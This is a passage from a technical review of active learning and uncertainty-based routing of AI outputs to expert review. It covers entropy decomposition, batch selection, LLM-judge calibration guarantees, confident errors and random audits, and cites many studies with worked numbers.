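Real data roughly followed this pattern. On 21 public datasets, with 100 random labels to start and a budget of 1,000, data efficiency and 1/Err had a correlation of 0.79. When the final error was below 10%, data efficiency was at least 3. Mussmann and Liang also generated two artificial datasets, each with two overlapping clouds of points. With heavy overlap, where even the best boundary is wrong about 21% of the time, uncertainty sampling saved almost no labels. With the clouds further apart and a best error of about 1%, it needed about 200 labels, compared with about 1,000 for random sampling. That ratio of about 5 is below the 23 or more that the formula predicts, but the formula describes the limit of very large budgets.

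Err is the error rate of the classifier trained on the labels, which can be very different from that of the system under review. A chatbot might get 95% of its facts right, while a classifier trained to predict experts' verdicts on its tone is wrong 30% of the time because the experts disagree about tone. The 30% error rate limits the saving to a factor of 1.7.

Label noise does the most harm when it is concentrated in one kind of item. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) describes two groups of equal size. In group A, 5% of the labels differ from the majority, while in group B the labels split evenly and nothing in the data predicts an item's label. An algorithm that samples each group in proportion to its impurity requests ten times as many labels from B as from A, and the labels from B do not improve the classifier. Random sampling does better here because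 it labels more items from A, where the extra labels might have cut the error to zero. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour of oversampling noisy items "noise-seeking" and avoids it by letting the classifier abstain on items whose possible labels are about equally likely.

### A bad start and a biased training set

Dasgupta and Hsu also show how an unlucky start can leave a model permanently worse than one trained on random labels. Their data lie in four groups along a line:

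| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The classifier labels everything to the right of a single cutoff as positive. The best cutoff lies between groups 1 and 2 and mislabels only the left half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%.

The first few random labels will mostly come from the two large groups. If none comes from group 2, the first cutoff falls around the middle of the line, in group 3. The most uncertain items are next to the cutoff, so every later label comes from group 3. The cutoff settles in the middle of group 3 and gets all of group 2 wrong, a 5% error that more labels chosen this way can't fix.

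Group 2 contains confident errors, which uncertainty sampling leaves unlabelled. Starting with 10 randomly chosen items has a 60% chance of missing the group, and starting with 50 has an 8% chance. Labelling a few random items in every round would also find the group eventually.

Dasgupta describes another solution, an algorithm that keeps every cutoff that is still plausible, not just the current best one, and requests labels for items those cutoffs classify differently. After the unlucky start, any cutoff between groups 1 and 4 is still plausible. These cutoffs classify group 2 differently, so the algorithm requests labels for that group. Dasgupta and Hsu's own method sorts the items into clusters, requests labels for random items from each cluster, and moves on from clusters where the labels are nearly all the same.

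Selection can distort training even if it overlooks no group. Training minimises the average loss on the labelled items, but this is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on all items only if the labelled items are a random sample. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, corrected this bias by giving less weight to items the selection rule was likely to pick. The correction helped linear regression, where each data point shifts the whole line. In neural networks, where a data point mostly affects predictions for similar items, it often made no difference or did harm. They conclude that the bias can help a large network with few labels because it discourages overfitting. They did not test language models, but if the same holds for one fine-tuned on a few hundred expert labels, an unrepresentative training set may do less damage than an overlooked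 group.

### Splitting the entropy

Dasgupta's remedy is to look for disagreement among plausible classifiers rather than uncertainty in a single classifier. Information theory provides a general way to measure that disagreement.

Let p be the share of experts who would reject an answer. We don't know p, so we describe our belief about it with a probability distribution. The mean of that distribution, m = E[p], is our predicted probability that the next expert will reject the answer. The total uncertainty about that expert's label, y, is the entropy H(m).

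If someone told us p, the next label would still be uncertain, with entropy H(p), because experts disagree. Averaging H(p) over our belief gives E[H(p)], the uncertainty we expect to remain even with perfect knowledge of the experts. This is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is whatever knowing p would remove:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

total = aleatoric + epistemic

The last term is the mutual information between y and p, which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. This reduction is the same in both directions, so the epistemic part measures how much we can expect to learn about p from one more label.

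In 2011 Houlsby and colleagues proposed a selection rule based on mutual information, called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Their unknown is the model's parameters instead of p. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal explain in *BatchBALD* (2019) that the score is high when the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible version of the model is confident, which can only happen if the versions disagree.

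Two answers, each with a predicted 50% chance of rejection, show the difference. For answer A, we know nothing about the experts' views, so every value of p is equally likely. This is a Beta(1,1) belief. For answer B, we started from the same belief and then saw 98 labels, 49 each way, which gives Beta(50,50). For a Beta(a,a) belief with a whole number a, the expected entropy in nats is

1/(a+1) + 1/(a+2) + … + 1/(2a)

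For A this is a single term, 1/2. For B it is 1/51 + … + 1/100 = 0.688.

| Answer | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Prediction after one more "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Beta(1,1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 66.7% |
| B, Beta(50,50) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 50.5% |

Entropy, margin and least confidence all rank the two answers equally because they depend only on m. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is nearly 40 times larger for A, and one label moves the prediction for A by 17 points, compared with half a point for the other answer.

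The usual signals from language models mostly give only m. Token probabilities describe a single distribution, and repeated samples are draws from it, so ten samples that split evenly could come from an item like A or one like B. Telling the two apart requires a belief about p, which can come from several versions of the model or from labels experts have already given.

### Near-duplicates in a batch

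BALD scores items one at a time, so its top-scoring items can overlap in the way Settles warned about. In the cutoff example, if experts must label seven answers at once, the seven most uncertain all lie next to 0.5. Their labels will almost certainly agree, which leaves about half the line to search. Seven evenly spaced answers would leave 1/8 of it, and choosing each of the seven after seeing the previous label would leave 1/128.

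Kirsch and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, after putting three slightly different copies of each training image into the pool. When they selected images in batches of ten, taking the ten with the highest BALD scores did worse than random sampling. Their alternative, BatchBALD, still performed well because it calculates how much information the labels of a whole batch would provide together, so a near-copy adds little to the score. On the original images, BatchBALD reached 90% accuracy with a median of 90 labels, compared with 120 for BALD.

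*Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) notes that redundant data are very common in industry but have been removed from standard benchmarks. Benchmark results may therefore overstate how well selecting the highest-scoring items works. The paper instead proposes drawing items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be drawn. On MNIST with four copies of each image, this method clearly beat taking the top BALD scores and roughly matched BatchBALD with far less computation.

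Noise can also weaken BatchBALD. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which BatchBALD picks the same point twice, because the point's aleatoric uncertainty adds enough to the score to offset most of the penalty for overlap.

### A test with an LLM judge

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) used the entropy split to choose which items experts should label when an LLM judge grades the rest. Lail works at Composo AI, an AI evaluation company.

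The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide over the possible labels. The method then counts this prediction as a certain number of expert labels, and Lail calls that number trust. If the judge predicts that 70% of experts would pass an answer, and trust is 5, the prediction counts as 3.5 passes and 1.5 fails. If two real experts then both fail the answer, the totals become 3.5 and 3.5, so the new prediction is 50/50, based on the equivalent of 7 labels. These totals define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels. A formula then gives both parts of the entropy without further calls to the judge.

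A small regression sets how much to trust the judge's prediction on each item. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles labelled items. It learns from ordinary expert labels, and Lail considers a few hundred enough.

The first experiment used 500 simulated three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known exactly. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions gave no information about the die's bias, and others gave nearly all of it. Between 0 and 10 actual rolls served as expert labels. The entropy of a die's true probabilities represented expert disagreement, and the error was the distance between the estimated and true probabilities.

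The two parts separated well. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true disagreement, while the aleatoric estimate had correlations of −0.12 and 0.45. As rolls accumulated, the epistemic part fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric part stayed at 0.85 to 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. The separation was easier because Lail gave the regression information about how informative each description was.

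Sending experts the items with the lowest stated confidence worked no better than picking items at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge's average confidence was 90.9 for dice it had no information about and 0.4 for dice described only as weighted, although its error was almost the same for both groups (0.53 and 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 2). When the description included nearly all the relevant information, the error fell to 0.007, but the confidence was only 14.8.

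The dice experiment couldn't show whether selecting items by epistemic score works better than selecting them by entropy. Whenever this judge had no information, it predicted equal chances for all three sides, so high entropy and lack of information nearly always occurred together.

**Human disagreement.** The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Lail gave the method between 0 and 10 of these labels per pair, then used each selection rule to choose 10% of the pairs for further labels. Lail measured how much closer the estimates came to the judgments of annotators whose labels had been withheld from the method.

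| Selection rule | Error removed | Difference from entropy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part (mutual information) | 15.0 | +6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 | +6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Estimated value of one more label | 12.7 | +4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Spread of the belief | 12.1 | +3.9 (−1.7 to 10.7) |
| Random | 8.3 | +0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 | n/a |
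| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |
| Entropy after adding the known labels | 6.9 | −1.2 (−6.0 to 3.3) |

Ranking pairs by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking them by entropy, for the same number of expert labels. But sending experts the pairs with the fewest existing labels first did about as well as the epistemic ranking, and it needs no model. The difference between these two methods was 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1.

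The two rules tied because the regression gave nearly every pair the same trust, worth about five labels. The pairs therefore differed in evidence mainly by how many labels they already had, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label count. Lail acknowledges that the experiment tested only this part of the method on real data. A better test would need items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge and have many labels each, but Lail knows of no public dataset with both.

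There are also statistical reasons for caution. Lail's planned main comparison, in the third row of the table, was inconclusive, and the winning row was exploratory. With seven rules compared against entropy, one clear win is weaker evidence than it would be if only that rule had been tested. Each experiment also used one judge and one prompt design.

For uncertainty-triggered review, the bottom half of the table may matter more than the top, because entropy and stated confidence, the two obvious scores for building a review queue, did no better than random sampling. The rules that beat random sampling all used the number of labels each pair already had. In a fresh batch of outputs, no item has any labels, so choosing the items with the fewest labels is the same as random sampling. If trust is also equal, Lail's analysis implies that the epistemic and entropy rankings nearly agree, and in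 a simulation with equal evidence the gap between them was exactly zero. The gain on ChaosNLI is therefore evidence about which items should get a second or third label, but it provides little evidence about which should get a first.

### Routing by reducible loss

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split to decide whether a system should answer, pass the case to an expert or stronger model, or abstain. It divides the expected loss from answering into an irreducible part, which remains even if the system predicts exactly what share of annotators would choose each label, and a reducible part, which comes from the model's mistakes. Routing removes the reducible part but adds a fixed penalty, and abstaining has its own fixed penalty.

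Suppose routing costs 0.10 and abstaining costs 0.38:

| | Irreducible | Reducible | Cost of answering | Cost of routing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Route |
| Item 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Abstain |

A rule based on total uncertainty would treat these items the same and pay an expert for both.

Peale and colleagues estimate reducible and irreducible loss by grouping items by the model's predicted class and confidence, then using a calibration set with several labels per item to measure how much annotators disagree within each group. On artificial data, routing by reducible loss clearly beat routing by total uncertainty. On three real datasets (labelled photographs and two sets of sentence pairs, including ChaosNLI), it made little difference once the model was calibrated, because items with high total loss also tended to have high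 irreducible loss. Before calibration, the method did much better than routing by total uncertainty, but most of that advantage came from correcting the calibration rather than separating the two kinds of loss. Peale and colleagues suggest checking whether the separation matters for a given task before building a router around it.

The real-data results are consistent with Lail's. In Lail's experiment, the sentence pairs differed in how many labels they already had, which entropy doesn't measure. Peale and colleagues had no such differences to use. Their theory also assumes that routing reveals the full distribution of annotators' views, while a real system usually gets one expert's answer.

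### When the experts disagree

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) argues that disagreement among experts is often information rather than noise. Active learning usually assumes that each item has one true label, that annotators supply it without error, and that every item costs the same to label. In tasks such as detecting hate speech, competent people give different answers for good reasons, and the correct description of an item may be that 60% of people find it offensive. A high-entropy prediction can then be accurate, so Gruber and colleagues consider entropy sampling unsuitable for such tasks. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. One alternative they cite, from Baumler and colleagues, trains a second model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then selects the items where that prediction differs most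 from the first model's entropy.

Even a contested item can be worth several labels if the goal is to learn how expert opinion divides. Estimating an even split with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 25 labels. A queue that collects only one label per item records one expert's opinion as if it were the answer.

Asking experts to think harder may not settle such items either. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators rated on a six-point scale how confident they were about whether a text or image supported a statement. Confidence was highest when annotators agreed unanimously, but it stayed fairly high when they split, which suggests that many were confident in conflicting readings.

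More of a review queue goes to contested items when models are uncertain about the same items that divide people, and with text they often are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models and found that they disagreed with each other substantially more on texts where human coders disagreed. Most models' answers also varied more with the wording of the prompt on those texts. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) examined three models' stated confidence in educational scoring. All three were less confident when human scorers had split. Claude Haiku's average confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.833 (1.16 standard deviations), while Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980 (0.53 standard deviations).

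Gaps of that size can greatly change what a review queue contains. Suppose experts disagree on a fifth of all items, and confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for contested and unanimous items. If the queue is the tenth of items with the lowest confidence, about 60% of it would be contested with a gap of 1.16 standard deviations, and a little under 40% with a gap of 0.53. Those shares are about three times and nearly twice the share in a random sample.

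The link looks weaker for images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) concludes "largely not", based on two datasets with several annotators per image, where the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Even when the correlation is low, the remaining uncertainty may not be the kind an expert label can reduce, because a badly calibrated model can also be uncertain for no good reason.

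LLM judges also make more mistakes on contested items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts was right 93% of the time when all five agreed, 80% when a majority did, and 75.5% when there was only a plurality. Some of those mistakes are debatable, because several annotators rejected the answer counted as right.

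*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) separates two measures of how well model uncertainty matches human uncertainty. The first is whether the model is more uncertain on items that divide people more, and the second is how close its predicted split is to the real one. A model can do well on the first and still underestimate disagreement on every item. Its uncertainty would then be good enough to rank items and set aside the most contested, but not to estimate how many experts would reject a particular answer.

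Training can also change how closely a model's uncertainty matches disagreement among annotators. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models with 8 billion parameters on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. Before training, the correlation between the models' confidence and annotator disagreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.66, depending on the model and task. These correlations also reflect whether the model chose the majority label, so they do not measure uncertainty alone. Training on majority labels made the models more accurate but left them overconfident on items that divided annotators. Training that also used the annotators' disagreement raised the correlations to between 0.70 and 0.79, with no loss of accuracy.

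A review loop that keeps only one verdict per item trains its model in the first of these ways. The model may then become confident about contested items, which drop out of the queue even though the experts still disagree. Keeping every expert's verdict, instead of only the majority's, makes it possible to notice this.

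## Tests of how many errors a review queue catches

If experts review outputs only to correct errors, and not to retrain the model, a review queue can be judged by the share of the system's errors it contains. Experts who review a random 20% of outputs catch about 20% of the errors. A queue ranked by uncertainty is worth building only if it helps experts catch clearly more errors with the same number of reviews.

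### From a score to a queue

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as sending experts every output with a confidence below 90%. The number of outputs this flags is hard to predict, and the rule works only if the confidence scores are well calibrated. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested it in *Trust or Escalate*, using GPT-4-turbo as a judge to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. They accepted every judgment with a confidence of at least 90% and aimed for 90% agreement with people. The accepted judgments met that target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

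With a budget, experts instead review the most uncertain 2% or 20% of outputs, so the workload is known in advance but the error rate among the remaining outputs is not. Small budgets also don't change that error rate much. In the earlier example, experts who reviewed 200 of 10,000 answers found 60 of the 500 errors, or 12%, but the error rate among the unreviewed answers only fell from 5% to about 4.5%.

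A team that needs a particular error rate can instead set the threshold using a random sample that experts have labelled. The calculation needs a safety margin, because the sample will often have a lower error rate than the rest of the data.

### How HyPAC sets its thresholds

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, label data with a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. Each item gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, by default one minus the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. The system uses the fast model's answer if the score is at most u₁, the reasoning model's if it is between u₁ and u₂, and an expert's if it is above u₂. The two thresholds are set as follows:

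1. The team draws a random calibration set from the data and runs both models on it.
2. Experts label each calibration item with probability p, which was 0.9 in the experiments.
3. For every pair of thresholds, software estimates the error rate that the routing would have produced. Expert answers count as correct, and each error found gets a weight of 1/p to make up for the items that nobody labelled.
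4. The software adds a margin to each estimate: upper bound = estimated error + z × s/√m. Here m is the number of calibration items, s is the standard deviation of the weighted errors, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.
5. Among the pairs whose upper bound is below the target, the software chooses the cheapest.

Suppose the target error rate is 5% and experts label all 300 calibration items. If a pair of thresholds produces nine errors, the estimate is 3% and the upper bound is 3% + 1.645 × 17.1%/√300 = 4.6%, so the pair passes. With ten errors the bound is 5.04% and the pair fails, so the measured error rate has to be about 3% or lower to meet the 5% target.

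The guarantee is that for at least 95% of calibration sets, the true error rate over all items will be below the target. This rate includes the items that experts labelled, so the error rate among unreviewed items can be higher than the target. If experts label 8,000 of 10,000 items, a 5% limit allows 500 errors, which would all be among the other 2,000, so a quarter of the unreviewed outputs could be wrong.

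In its headline result, HyPAC cost 78.5% less than having experts label everything on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and had an error rate of 4%. This is weak evidence about how well it catches errors, because the reasoning model alone gets 96% of these problems right, which already meets the 5% error target. The saving also leaves out the about 270 expert labels that Zeng and colleagues used to calibrate HyPAC on 300 of the 500 problems. Counting those labels would reduce the saving over all 500 problems to about 37%, although the calibration cost matters less for a large dataset.

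MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge exam questions, is a better test because the reasoning model gets 18.4% of them wrong. HyPAC reduced the error rate to 4.1% at about half the cost of using only experts, so experts labelled at most 51% of the questions. The experiment didn't include random routing, but its performance can be roughly estimated. Random review removes errors in proportion to the number of questions reviewed, so reducing the error rate from 18.4% to 4.1% would require reviewing about 78% of them. By that estimate, routing by uncertainty needed about a third fewer expert labels than random routing would have.

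The saving depends on having good models. With two models based on Llama 8B that solved only 13% and 35% of a set of logic puzzles, HyPAC cost 20% more than using experts alone.

The guarantee assumes that experts are always right, that each more expensive source is at least as accurate as the cheaper ones, and that later items come from the same distribution as the calibration items. The margin in step 4 is also approximate and works best with large samples. In some tests, errors exceeded the target more often than they should have. Zeng and colleagues also tested margins that are valid for any sample size, but these saved less.

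The assumption about later items is the easiest to break in practice. If a company changes its refund policy, its chatbot may keep giving the old answer with the same confidence. An answer that skipped review before will still skip it, even though it is now wrong.

Zeng and colleagues tested a milder shift by calibrating on ordinary photographs and then labelling brightened ones. As the brightness increased, the saving fell from 41% to 21%, while the error rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, below the 5% target. The thresholds were fixed, so the saving must have fallen because more images had high uncertainty scores and went to costlier sources. When a shift makes the model less confident, the team pays for more reviews, but the guarantee may well still hold. The refund example is more dangerous because the change does not show up in the scores.

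*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), which describes an earlier method with one threshold, avoids this problem for a finished batch by choosing the calibration items at random from that batch. The guarantee doesn't depend on later outputs being similar to the batch, but it doesn't cover those outputs either.

### A guarantee for judgments nobody reviews

Jung and colleagues limit errors only among the judgments that the system accepts. For a target of 90%, they guarantee that at least 90% of the accepted judgments agree with what most people prefer. In their experiments, this guarantee has at most a 10% chance of failing because of an unlucky calibration set.

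The method starts with a strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the calibration items above it. It then uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It repeats this at lower thresholds and stops before the bound exceeds the limit. With 100 accepted items and a 10% limit, the method allows at most five disagreements.

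To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and average the probabilities. If Mistral-7B's confidence is too low, the system sends the comparison to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If all three models' confidence is too low, the system gives no judgment.

| Data and target agreement | Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that met the target |
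|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, fixed threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, threshold from data, no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries, 90% | Three judges, threshold with margin | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4, fixed threshold | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4, threshold from data, no margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Three judges, threshold with margin | 63.2% | 91.0% |

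The guarantee held about as often as promised, but the system declined to judge 44% of the summary comparisons. Jung and colleagues did not send these to people. A team that did would still have a large queue, and reviewers would disagree about those comparisons more than average. On chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons the system declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on those it judged.

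This guarantee also requires calibration data that resemble the later data. To test what happens when the two differ, Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it judged slightly fewer comparisons. That is reassuring for a team that adds a new model, but the difference was fairly small because all the conversations came from the same website.

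### Comparisons with random review

Few of these experiments also send people the same number of randomly chosen items for comparison. *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does, using six text datasets of roughly 1,000 items each, with tasks such as sorting news stories by topic and deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The study asked GPT-3.5 to label each item using seven versions of the question, then calculated the entropy of its answers. People labelled the items with the highest entropy, and the model's majority answer became the label for the rest.

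Li and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of the combined labels directly. They trained the same small classifier on each set of labels and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines missed items with false alarms. People labelled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each dataset, which makes 24 comparisons with random routing:

| Signal used for routing | Average gain over random (F1 points) | Comparisons won |
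|---|---|---|
| Entropy over seven different prompts | 4.0 | 23 of 24 |
| Stated confidence | 2.4 | 19 of 24 |
| Entropy over one repeated prompt | 0.3 | 14 of 24 |

The study is better known for an improvement of "up to 21%", which comes from a test on a dataset of tweets in which people labelled 40% of the items. The classifier scored 55.9 with entropy routing and 46.2 with random routing. The 46.2 looks like an unlucky result, since random routing scored 50.3 when people labelled only 20%. At the budgets on either side of 40%, the improvement was about 7%.

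The average gain of 4 points is more representative, and it can be useful. On news topics, the classifier matched one trained entirely on human labels when people labelled only the 60% of stories with the highest entropy. When people labelled the same number of stories chosen at random, the classifier scored 2.4 points lower. On the two hardest tasks, detecting opinions about abortion and predicting which conversations would turn hostile, any use of the model's labels made the classifier worse.

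Repeating a single prompt hardly helped because the model usually gave the same answer every time, so most items had an entropy of zero. Single-prompt labels were also slightly worse on some datasets, which explains part of the difference.

*Active Learning for NLP with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024), a university course project, had GPT-3.5 label each item three times at a low temperature and sent the item to a person if the three labels were not all the same. A small classifier trained on the combined labels came within three percentage points of one trained on human labels for news topics and film reviews. For sorting questions by type, accuracy fell from 94% to 74%. Wang points out that the method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes all three times. The project did not compare the method with sending items to a person at random.

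Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, report that their method reduced human effort by 24% to 45%. They tested it on 1,034 sets of options that a search engine offers to clarify a vague query. People had rated each set from 1 to 5 on five qualities. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Command R+ and Mistral 7B each gave a rating and a stated confidence, and the majority rating became the label. An item went to human review if the average confidence was too low or the four confidence scores were too far apart. Tavakoli and Zamani set both thresholds for each task using a 10% sample with human ratings.

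The final labels agreed well with the human ratings, with a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 to 0.85. No single model scored above 0.38. But the study simulated human review by copying in the same human ratings it used for scoring, so every reviewed item was automatically correct. Reviewing 55% to 76% of the items this way would have produced high agreement even if they had been chosen at random.

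A stricter test is to look only at the ratings that skipped review. Since reviewed items always match, any mismatch between the final labels and the human ratings must come from the accepted ones. The published counts of matches and mismatches give these approximate rates:

| Task | Items reviewed | Accepted ratings that differ from the human rating | GPT-4o's ratings that differ, over all items |
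|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 55% | 51% | 65% |
| Overall quality | 74% | 53% | 68% |
| Coverage | 74% | 71% | 64% |
| Diversity | 76% | 68% | 65% |
| Order of options | 70% | 60% | 63% |

On every task, more than half the accepted ratings were wrong, though usually by only one point. On coverage and diversity, they were wrong more often than GPT-4o's ratings of the whole dataset. The comparison is inexact because the accepted ratings came from a vote of four models, which may have been less accurate than GPT-4o alone. Still, it gives little reason to think the method found errors much better than random review would have.

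### Confident errors

The main objection to uncertainty-triggered review is that it misses errors the model is confident about, and reviewing more outputs won't help until experts review nearly all of them.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are in versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They took trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, asked them again with small, natural changes to the prompt, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by how far that probability exceeded the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

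Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were on the "certain" side of the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure, so experts who reviewed every answer on the uncertain side would still have missed them. These errors also recurred across different prompts more consistently than other errors, so asking the question in several ways, as *CoAnnotating* does, may not expose them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found that Llama and Gemma gave many wrong answers with high certainty.

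These rates don't cover errors on questions that the models couldn't answer in the first place. The study left those questions out, and models may be either more or less certain when they get them wrong. Current large models may also have different rates.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could make the problem worse. Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) are less well calibrated, but their results for Mistral are mixed:

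| Measure of certainty | Dataset | Certain errors, base model | Certain errors, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Lead over second token | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% |
| Lead over second token | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
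| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

The share of errors made with certainty rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. The increase for semantic entropy matters most for teams that can't see token probabilities. After instruction tuning, a larger share of Mistral's wrong answers were much the same each time it answered the question.

A second model may reveal an error by answering the question correctly and so disagreeing with the first. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, and found that their errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical errors. If two models make 100 errors each, they share roughly 17 to 28. These counts are approximate because the paper is inconsistent about what it divides the shared errors by. Even when both models are wrong, their answers may differ, which would still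 flag the item.

That is encouraging, but it covers errors at every level of certainty, not just the confident ones. A second model will also sometimes disagree with a correct answer and add it to the queue. The review rule also has to compare the models' answers. Tavakoli and Zamani's rule compared how confident the four models were, so four equally confident models could give four different ratings without triggering a review.

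Simhi and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal states to detect confident errors. The classifiers did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods on a score designed for such errors. That is a small gain for a method that needs access to the model's internals and a collection of its known mistakes. The classifiers also did worse when their training examples hadn't been collected for the specific model. They lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when the style of prompt changed, so a team might not have to retrain them whenever it edits a prompt.

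**Random audits.** Experts check a random sample of the outputs that were not flagged, so a confident error is as likely to be selected as any other unflagged output. The audit catches few errors. If experts audit 50 of the unflagged answers in the earlier example, where about 4.5% are wrong, they should find two or three errors. But the team can use the results to learn when its threshold has stopped working and change it.

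In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) automate that adjustment for labelling cells in tissue images. For each cell, software lists the cell types that are plausible given the model's scores. If only one type is listed, the cell gets that label without review. If several are listed, the cell goes to an expert, who starts from the list. Experts also check a random 10% of every batch. When the lists leave out the true type too often, the software makes later lists longer, which sends more cells to experts. When the lists include the true type more often than necessary, the software makes later lists shorter.

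The method guarantees that, over a long run, wrong automatic labels will make up no more than the target share of the cells outside the audit. This guarantee depends on the random checks, which give an unbiased estimate of the error rate in each batch no matter how the data have changed. Unlike HyPAC, the method therefore does not need later data to resemble the calibration data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on images of pancreas, lung and ovary tissue with 61,000 to 151,000 cells each, in batches of about 500. Cell types and their appearance varied greatly between regions. In most settings, the share of lists that left out the true type settled near the 10% target. This share is an upper limit on the labelling error. Up to 70% of cells went without expert review.

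They also compared the method with a threshold set only once. In 200 repetitions on the pancreas data, they calibrated on ten randomly chosen batches and then labelled the rest. The final error rates varied widely around 10% with one-time calibration, but stayed close to 10% with the audited method. The difference was larger within individual cell types, especially the rare endocrine cells, which make up 2% of the data. The audited method accepted almost no automatic labels for these cells because the model was unreliable on them.

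These experiments used labels derived from gene activity instead of live expert review. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues used 1,374 labels that a trained annotator had made over 37 rounds while moving through an image of colon tissue. The error rate stayed close to the target even with only about four audited cells per round.

The guarantee applies only over a long run, so a sudden change can cause many errors before the software adjusts. Auditing 1% of cells instead of 10% also worked, but the software adjusted more slowly. The error limit covers cells waiting for an expert as well as those that skipped review. If 70% of cells skip review and 10% are audited, a 10% limit on the unaudited cells allows nearly 13% of the automatic labels to be wrong.

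## Simulated comparisons of uncertainty sampling and random sampling

Researchers can also train a model on expert labels and judge a selection rule by how much the model improves. They nearly always simulate this test, using data that people or models have already labelled.

### How the simulations work

A simulation runs the usual active-learning loop, starting from a small set of labels. The software hides the other labels and reveals each one only when the selection rule picks that item. After each batch, the researchers retrain the model and measure its accuracy on a separate test set. They then repeat the process with random batches, ideally several times with different starting sets.

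In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) started with 30 labelled comments and revealed the labels of 50 more in each of ten rounds, for 530 labels in all.

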